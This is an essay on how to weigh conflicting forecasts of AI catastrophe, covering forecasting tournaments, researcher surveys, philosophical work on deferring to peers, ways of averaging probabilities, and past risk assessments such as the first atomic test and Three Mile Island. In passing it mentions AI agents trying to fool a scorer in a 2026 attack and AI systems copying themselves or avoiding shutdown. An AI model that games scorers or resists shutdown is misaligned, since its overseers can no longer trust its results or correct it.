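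Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence for trusting the low figures. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

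### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

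| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. It therefore seems fairer to count them as closer to one result, which favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a Bayes factor between 2 and 4. If the results were independent, the combined factor would be about 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or 65.

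The experts' advantage shrinks further if the climate questions are included. There, too, they expected more change than the superforecasters, but they were further from the truth. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own technology to advance quickly, and the AI specialists did better because AI did advance quickly.

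Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters generally failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

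The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It is flawed as a guide to catastrophe because it would have a perfect record until one happened.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It found practically no correlation between that accuracy and views on any of the long-term risks. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, neither Paul, who is calm about the risk, nor Ingrid, who is worried, can claim that the more accurate forecasters share their view.

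Other skilled forecasters don't settle the question either. One reader of the tournament's results noted that Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, has an excellent record and gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered possible reasons to favour Samotsvety, such as more time spent on the topic and more technical knowledge, but labelled them speculative. Trammell's filter would produce these same qualities in people whom the arguments had already persuaded.

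### From capabilities to catastrophe

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this doesn't necessarily mean they also underestimated AI risk. A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much their error about progress should matter. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour of every kind, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

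So the superforecasters would become more than four times as worried if they learned that powerful AI was coming. The experts would become more worried too, so the ratio between the groups would shrink only from about nine to about six. Most of their disagreement is about what happens after somebody builds such a system, which they can't learn from scores on a mathematics benchmark. The survey covered only 78 superforecasters and just over twenty AI experts, and its definition of extinction was looser than the tournament's.

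### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive approach, an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

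The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports how two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, changed their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left them still more than a factor of 160 apart. Many participants said that even these small changes weren't due to arguments they had heard during the project.

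Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's case well, though there may have been exceptions. A reader noticed that the worried group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this point out when they summarised the worried group's case. Soares's list and Carlsmith's differ in the same way, and that difference can move the same person's estimate from 3% to 87.5%.

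The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates a lot. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes should close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. One reason to expect a small effect is that if both sides thought one question would soon bring them together, they would already have moved closer.

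The sceptics said they would take real demonstrations more seriously than theory. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a related kind of demonstration, though the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to copy themselves or resist shutdown. A sceptic who is no more worried since then should be able to explain what the attack lacked as a demonstration.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer run. Both groups thought it very likely that AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would be built by 2100 (the sceptics gave it 90% and the worried group 88%). But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expect people to stay in charge for centuries alongside AI that is more capable than they are. The institute lists this as a puzzle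 for further research.

The two groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms such as a large fall in population or human wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, a factor of only 1.3 apart, even though their answers to another AI question differed by a factor of more than 160.

They also started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics began from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise traces the split over existential risk to people's assumptions about what causes what. The two groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested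 that the worried side has to rely on them, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs a theory to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another accepted this explanation but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

He has a point, but it isn't clear how far to apply it. A long argument deserves some discount for each step that could fail, though the discount need not bring the probability down to 0.1%. The sceptics seem to have felt this too, since many of them regarded their own figures as worryingly high.

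### What the surveys count

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than a tournament, but each person spends much less time on the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

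The researchers gave a median probability of 10% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier, but the typical researcher's worry may not have doubled. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. And when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. People giving quick estimates tend to choose round numbers like 5% and 10%. If these researchers did, a small change in who answered could have moved the median back down.

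The same survey asked when machines will be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people can. The researchers' median date for a 50% chance of this was 2042 when the question was about every task and 2098 when it was about every occupation. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. In the 2023 round AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about tasks, so individual researchers weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. But the 56-year gap still suggests that many have no settled forecast and are reacting to the wording. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

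The form of the answer can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. That is ten thousand times the gap between Ingrid and Paul. The examples given with the questions may have contributed. A member of the institute's staff thinks the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the question and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous.

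News reports are also often unclear about which event was forecast. In the late spring of 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, used the panel as its best source on whether AI will kill us *all*, and concluded that it probably won't but the chances are worryingly high. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought such a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely.

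### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it used 1,580. The 10% who replied may have been more worried than the rest. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the 51% of respondents who gave such an estimate would correspond to only about 34% of everyone contacted. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

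The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Their employees see the newest systems first and have the most money at stake.

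The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is normal for superforecasters but unusual for professors. The professors who do it may be more open to strange ideas than most.

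It also isn't obvious who counts as an expert on AI risk. In Field's 2025 survey, the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, which is central to the case for alarm. So someone can be skilled at building AI systems without having studied the main argument for alarm, while those who have studied it closely have been through Trammell's filter.

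### Correcting a known error

The institute's panel has tracked experts' forecasts of AI progress since 2025, and the experts also disagree a great deal about capabilities. One question was whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

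In its 2026 reports, the institute says that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The tournament's forecasters had made the same mistake in 2022. Anyone using a group's forecasts can adjust for errors that are consistently in one direction, so Ingrid and Paul should probably both expect more capable systems, sooner, than the median expert does. They shouldn't adjust too much, because the volunteers who predicted 2025's benchmark scores were about right. Those volunteers' median date for machines that beat people at every cognitive task was 2030, twelve years before the AI Impacts researchers' date for something similar. But one year of accurate benchmark predictions is weak support for the 2030 date.

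There is no such correction for catastrophe, because nobody knows in which direction the experts are wrong. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also asking them how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers needn't add up to 100%. Ingrid might say that the evidence supports a catastrophe at 10% and counts against one at 30%, which leaves 60% for what nobody knows. Paul might say 0.1% and 40%. They would then agree that most of the question is still open, which their original estimates of 20% and 0.2% had hidden.

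## How much to defer to other people

No group of experts has shown that it can foresee an AI catastrophe, but Ingrid still has to decide how much weight to give the capable people who disagree with her. If she ignores them, she is assuming that she reads the evidence better than they do, but if she simply adopts their estimate, she disregards her own years of study.

### Two figures

It helps to separate Herd's two figures, the first impression and the all-things-considered estimate. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, calls them "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Ingrid can consistently say that the risk looks like 20% to her but that she believes it is 8% because people she respects put it lower.

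A group that publishes only all-things-considered estimates looks more united than it is. Suppose five colleagues have first impressions of 2%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 50%. They talk for a year, and each moves four-fifths of the way towards the average of 20%. Then they publish 16%, 17%, 18%, 22% and 26%. An outsider would probably think that five people had examined the evidence separately and nearly agreed, when their first impressions differed by a factor of 25. She will therefore trust the average too much, even though it is the same as before.

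Heavy deference also gives great influence to whoever speaks first. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person combines his own estimate with the average of the guesses so far, and the more people defer to that average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. If everyone's guess is based 90% on the average and 10% on their own estimate, the first guess still makes up about 66% of the average after a hundred people. Without deference it would make up 1%. Only a few people wrote about AI risk early on, so if later arrivals deferred to them heavily, their views may still make up a good part of today's average opinion.

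Lewis thinks publishing a first impression is usually more helpful, because others can combine it with their own. Ingrid should give both her first impression and the figure she would act on, because a minister may need the second.

### Disagreement between equals

Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, having agreed beforehand that you are equally good at judging finishes. You are confident that horse A won, and she is just as confident that horse B did. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that you should now think each of you is equally likely to be right. He calls this the equal weight view, and the philosopher David Christensen is sympathetic to it.

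Elga argues against favouring your own view when you disagree with someone you consider an equally good judge. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right whenever the two of you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you could conclude that you were the better judge without having learned who was right in any of them.

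On this view, your confidence that you are right should match the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement of this kind, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. This doesn't require you to meet everyone halfway. Elga uses an example of Christensen's in which two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill. You get $28 and your friend gets $280. You would have said beforehand that if her answer struck you as insane, she had probably made a mistake, so you can favour your own. But if your answer strikes her as equally insane, and such clashes have gone each way about half the time, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right.

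Ingrid's and Paul's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred, and each finds the other's absurd. When people disagree about a restaurant bill, they know how far to trust that feeling, because somebody always does the sum again. Nobody has ever settled a dispute about AI catastrophe, so neither Ingrid nor Paul knows how often the feeling is right, and they can't use it to decide whose estimate is better.

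There is a tie only if Ingrid and Paul are equals, and Elga offers no general method for rating other people's judgement. Thinking Complete's *Epistemic modesty* (2017) uses a stricter definition of an equal: someone who is as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and also shares your basic assumptions. Ingrid and Paul fail that test if, like the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, they start from different views of how the world changes. They probably also disagree about whether companies will cut corners and whether training can give a system the right aims. If Ingrid may count those disagreements against Paul, she will conclude that he is usually wrong about AI and that she needn't change her view at all. If she must set them aside as part of the dispute, she can compare little except years of experience and general good sense.

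### The case for giving up most of your own view

Lewis argues that people should defer to others much more than they usually do. In nearly all cases, he says, your own conviction should count no more than that of one other equally good judge, and less than that of somebody who knows more.

He imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons. A third person, Oliver, knows only their two figures, so he averages them and says 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver would do better this way than by favouring either of them, so Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. Adam's 80% already takes into account the leaves he has seen, so he would be counting them twice if he used them as a reason to favour his own figure.

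Averaging works better still with more people. If a hundred people make independent guesses that scatter around the truth, the average will typically be about a tenth as far off as one person's guess. Judgements about AI risk don't fit this model well, because people who read the same books make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

Lewis is most convincing on the excuses people give for not deferring. One excuse is that they have a knock-down argument. Paul might say that a dangerous system can simply be switched off, but AI safety researchers have heard this and are still worried, so he is more likely to have missed something than they are. Another excuse is that they have an insight others lack. Lewis suggests they show it to people who disagree and see whether those people change their views. Both sides did this in the eight-week project and hardly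 anyone changed their views, which by Lewis's test should have made both sides less impressed with their own arguments.

His rule of thumb is to believe the experts if they agree and to have little confidence in any answer if they don't. The second half doesn't help Ingrid and Paul, because they need a number to act on and someone with "little confidence in any answer" could put the risk at 1% or at 30%.

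The advice to defer may also undermine itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that many able philosophers reject, so a consistently modest person might have to stop being modest. Lewis admits this and makes an exception for modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant. I don't think this matters much for AI risk, since milder rules about deferring have the same problem.

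### What averaging leaves out

Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one is 80% sure of a claim while the other is 20% sure. The evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that once the two have formed their opinions, this view counts only those opinions and ignores what the evidence supports. He accepts that the person who got it right may have some reason to move, but not as far as the one who got it wrong.

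His other example is more worrying for a close-knit office. The evidence supports 30%, but one colleague has misread it as supporting 70% and another as supporting 90%. They meet and average their estimates to 80%. If the equal weight view is correct, it is now reasonable for them to believe 80%, though neither can give a good reason for it. This could happen among Ingrid's worried colleagues or Paul's calm ones.

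Kelly's objection is hard to turn into advice, because Ingrid and Paul each believe they are the one who read the evidence correctly. But it shows why a horse race is a poor model for their dispute. Spectators have only their impressions to compare once the race is over, whereas Ingrid and Paul can go back through the arguments about AI and find the step where they disagree. It makes sense to do that first, and then to average their estimates if they still differ.

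### When nobody gains by being right

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another argument against modesty. He argues that experts deserve trust where institutions reward someone for being right, as the stock market does. In many other fields, the people who could correct a mistake may gain nothing by doing so, and an outsider can sometimes see the mistake.

AI risk looks like such a field. People who correctly predicted human extinction couldn't be rewarded for it, because they would be dead. Engineers advance by building better systems, and superforecasters earn their reputations on questions that have answers within a year or two. Ingrid therefore has some reason to distrust a consensus in any of these groups.

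Lewis would ask Ingrid why her judgement is any better than the experts', since nobody pays her for being right either. He also doubts that bad incentives often make experts worse than chance. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its drug works, and that evidence is easier to get if the drug does work. He has looked at people with a reputation for correctly defying the experts, and thinks they are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. So Yudkowsky's argument gives Ingrid a reason to be less sure of what the experts say, but not enough reason to return to her own 20%.

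But if everybody deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. To avoid this, Lewis suggests arguing from the first impression but acting on the all-things-considered estimate. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own economic theories but says that a dictator, even Sumner himself, should carry out the policy that most economists favour.

### Choosing whom to follow

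*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Subtler cases involve what Ballantyne calls "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from several fields. Researchers explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

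AI risk is a question that spans several fields. AI engineers know how training changes a system, but not necessarily how governments behave in a crisis. Historians of technology know how societies coped with earlier machines, but may not be able to tell whether AI resembles those machines. Forecasters are practised with probabilities, and AI safety researchers know the arguments best, partly because people who weren't convinced have left the field. Anyone who gives a single figure for the whole risk is therefore making some judgements outside their expertise. Ballantyne thinks people may freely investigate questions outside their field but should be much less confident about the answers.

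It also matters who draws the boundaries between fields, a question that Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises against Ballantyne. In Lewis's example, someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible might have asked experts on explosives, who would probably have said no, whereas the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers think, but only for people with a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which is what Ingrid and Paul disagree about.

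Suppose, for illustration, that engineers put the risk at 5%, safety researchers at 30%, and forecasters and historians at 0.5% each. Ingrid thinks the people who have studied the danger deserve most weight, so she gives safety researchers 60%, engineers 20% and the others 10% each. Her weighted average is 19%. Paul ignores the safety researchers because he considers them self-selected, gives engineers 20% and splits the rest between forecasters and historians. His average is 1.4%. Both have sincerely deferred to experts, yet Ingrid's estimate has barely changed. Paul's has changed more, but it is still far closer to his old figure than to hers. They could each ask whether they would have chosen the same weights if the safety researchers had said 0.5% and the forecasters 30%.

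As a compromise for difficult cases, Lewis suggests working out for yourself how the parts of a question fit together, then taking the probabilities from the people who know each part. Ingrid could ask engineers whether training will give systems the intended aims, and historians whether governments would act in time. However, she would still choose the parts herself, and Carlsmith's and Soares's lists show how much that choice can matter.

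### Judging people by their track records

Ingrid could look for individuals who have been right before, instead of choosing a profession to defer to. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) examined the track record of Yudkowsky, who had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

Garfinkel lists several of Yudkowsky's old predictions. At about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team would probably build an AI surpassing humans by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insight and needing little computing power, but the systems that later succeeded needed enormous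 amounts. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples, which limits what they can show. Someone who has made forty bold predictions can supply five embarrassing ones whether he was right half the time or 80% of the time. Garfinkel later explained that he had formed a poor impression of the record from old documents and then used the examples that came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about deference, but still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. I find the nanotechnology case hard to dismiss because it closely resembles the later claim about AI.

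One critic replied that anyone who makes large claims about a new subject will have a mixed track record, and that cautious people look better mainly because they have claimed less. Published records also make people who report all-things-considered estimates look better than those who report first impressions. The critic would correct Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence, perhaps by halving them, and still take his general picture very seriously. He thought a factor of two would seldom change which projects a funder should support.

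Another commenter answered that the differences can be far larger. Work to prevent extinction from an engineered plague only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who is 99.99% sure of an AI catastrophe will value that work at least 5,000 times less than someone who puts the chance at 50% or below. The critic has a good case about where to look for ideas, but a habit of overconfidence matters a great deal when settling on a probability, which is what Ingrid and Paul are trying to do.

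Garfinkel adds that accepting an idea early is weak evidence of being reliable. A pioneer may have seen something others missed, or may have been more willing to believe it before there was enough evidence. People who first dismissed an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

Even a complete record can be hard to score, because the result depends on which parts of a view are counted. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls telling an incredulous Yudkowsky in 2009 that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. Yudkowsky looks much the better judge of timing. But according to Aaronson, Yudkowsky too failed to foresee that progress would come from making neural networks larger, and seemed to expect somebody to make a revolutionary discovery.

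Aaronson thinks his mistake was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. He meant to express complete uncertainty, but in practice he assumed that things would stay much the same. Paul may be making the same mistake if his 0.2% estimate is based on the idea that nobody can know.

A forecaster's track record sometimes supports deferring to them when their reasoning doesn't. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI researcher Peter Norvig says that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions seem to rest on little more than extending curves, but that many of them came true and Kurzweil has done better than Norvig himself. Norvig hadn't resolved the conflict, but he was leaning more towards Kurzweil over time.

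### Aaronson's 2%

Aaronson had written that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this as his estimate of the risk from AI. When asked to defend it, he kept the 2%, but only as the chance that AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought a catastrophe that involved AI in some way was much more likely, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything.

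Later he joked that he had reached 2% by "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". His friends who worry about AI would consider about 50% sane, and his other friends about 0.1%. He took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%

He said this ensured that both camps would sneer at him equally. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the same two figures is about 25%, so he could have given the same friends equal weight and reached an estimate more than ten times as high.

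The geometric mean of probabilities has a flaw. If Aaronson had averaged the two camps' chances of survival in the same way, 50% and 99.9% would have given him 71%, and a 2% chance of catastrophe doesn't fit with a 71% chance of avoiding it. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this, because it gives consistent answers whichever way round the question is put. The three rules give these results:

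| Rule | Aaronson's friends (50% and 0.1%) | Ingrid and Paul (20% and 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 2.2% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think that one camp has read the evidence correctly and you can't tell which. You then have a one in two chance of facing a 50% risk, which contributes 25% by itself, so the calm camp's figure hardly matters. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if you think that both camps have distorted the same evidence, and that each is as likely to have multiplied the odds by some factor as to have divided them by it. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the calm friends said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 3.1% to about 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 25%. A single estimate of zero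 would make the geometric result zero, whatever everyone else said.

The arithmetic mean has problems of its own. Suppose Ingrid thinks a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong, with probabilities of 50% and 40%, and Paul puts them at 5% and 4%. Averaging their final figures gives 10%, but averaging each step and then multiplying gives 6%. The result can also depend on whether they average before or after updating on new evidence. With a Bayes factor of 3, averaging first gives 25%, while updating first gives 22%. Wilson makes a related complaint about Elga's version of the equal weight view in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) tried several natural ways of making "equal weight" mathematically precise in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* and found that the obvious ones don't work.

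Whose estimates Aaronson counts also matters, but less than how he averages them. If he counted his worried friends twice, the geometric mean of probabilities would rise to 6%, and if he counted the others twice, it would fall to 0.8%. With the same changes, the arithmetic mean would range from 17% to 33%. The highest geometric mean is well below the lowest arithmetic mean, so anyone who reports what "the experts" think on average should also say which average they used.

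## How experts judged earlier dangers they could not test

All of these averages combine the guesses of people who have never seen an AI catastrophe. But scientists have had to judge other dangers they could not test, and it is now clearer how well they judged some of them.

### Setting fire to the air

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some of the physicists building the bomb worried that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and so on through the whole atmosphere.

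The bomb's own designers checked this. They worked in secret and badly wanted the test to go ahead because they thought they were racing Germany, although they would have died with everybody else if their answer had been wrong.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case for safety in August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists may not have used exactly the same reasoning beforehand. A fusion reaction can spread only if it heats the air faster than the hot air loses energy, mostly as radiation from its electrons. So they compared the two rates, choosing the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure of a number. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they collided with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains, but by less than a factor of three at the highest temperatures they considered. In their summary,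 quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they add that only bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could heat the air that much.

They ended less confidently, writing that the air might conceivably burn in some more complicated way. They called more work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

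In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent finds the bomb project's analysis convincing but points out that it contains no probability. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent couldn't see how anyone had calculated it. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and thought it was far too large.

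The air didn't catch fire, but this couldn't show which of them was right, because a safe test was almost certain either way. Later calculations were more informative. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

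### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bomb, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers were counting on lithium-6 and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But lithium-7 reacted too, and according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), it supplied most of the energy.

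Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a scientific argument can fail. The underlying theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory can be right but the model built from it can leave something out, as happened with Castle Bravo. Or the calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

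The same laboratory made one calculation about fusion that held up and another that was badly wrong, and its scientists took both seriously. One difference is that the Bravo figure was a best guess, so a single missing reaction was enough to make it wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues had exaggerated the danger at each step, which left room for fairly large errors but gave little protection against a reaction they hadn't thought of.

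### The biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments of this kind. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide what to do next.

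Most of them wanted to get back to work, and some had careers that depended on it. They also had reasons to be strict. If they seemed careless, politicians might write harsher rules, and lawyers at the meeting warned that they could be sued if anyone was hurt.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be, without trying to calculate the probability of an epidemic. They matched each class with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't live outside them. They agreed not to do the most worrying experiments for the time being.

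Researchers could then test part of the danger. In the late 1970s a group at the US National Institutes of Health put DNA from polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The US government began to relax its rules around the same time, and this kind of work is not known to have caused an epidemic.

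James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. The biologists had probably overestimated the danger. That doesn't make the pause foolish, since they didn't know this in 1974 and lost fairly little by waiting. We can't tell from the good safety record whether the precautions were unnecessary or worked.

### The Reactor Safety Study

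In 1975, three years after Weinberg complained that nobody could prove engineers had thought of every path to a reactor disaster, the US government published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the most thorough attempt yet to list those paths. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The Atomic Energy Commission had ordered the study when it was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

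Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that few of these accidents would kill many people. The summary of its study compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. The team thought its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

The study drew heavy criticism, and the government asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in 1978 that Rasmussen's method was a real advance, but that the data were often poor and some of the statistics bad. It couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated". It also thought the summary gave a misleading picture of the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation, withdrew its endorsement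 of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for a combined total of a little over 400 years. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of a core melting in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was five times higher, the chance was about 10%. The accident is some evidence that his figure was too low, though one accident isn't enough to be sure.

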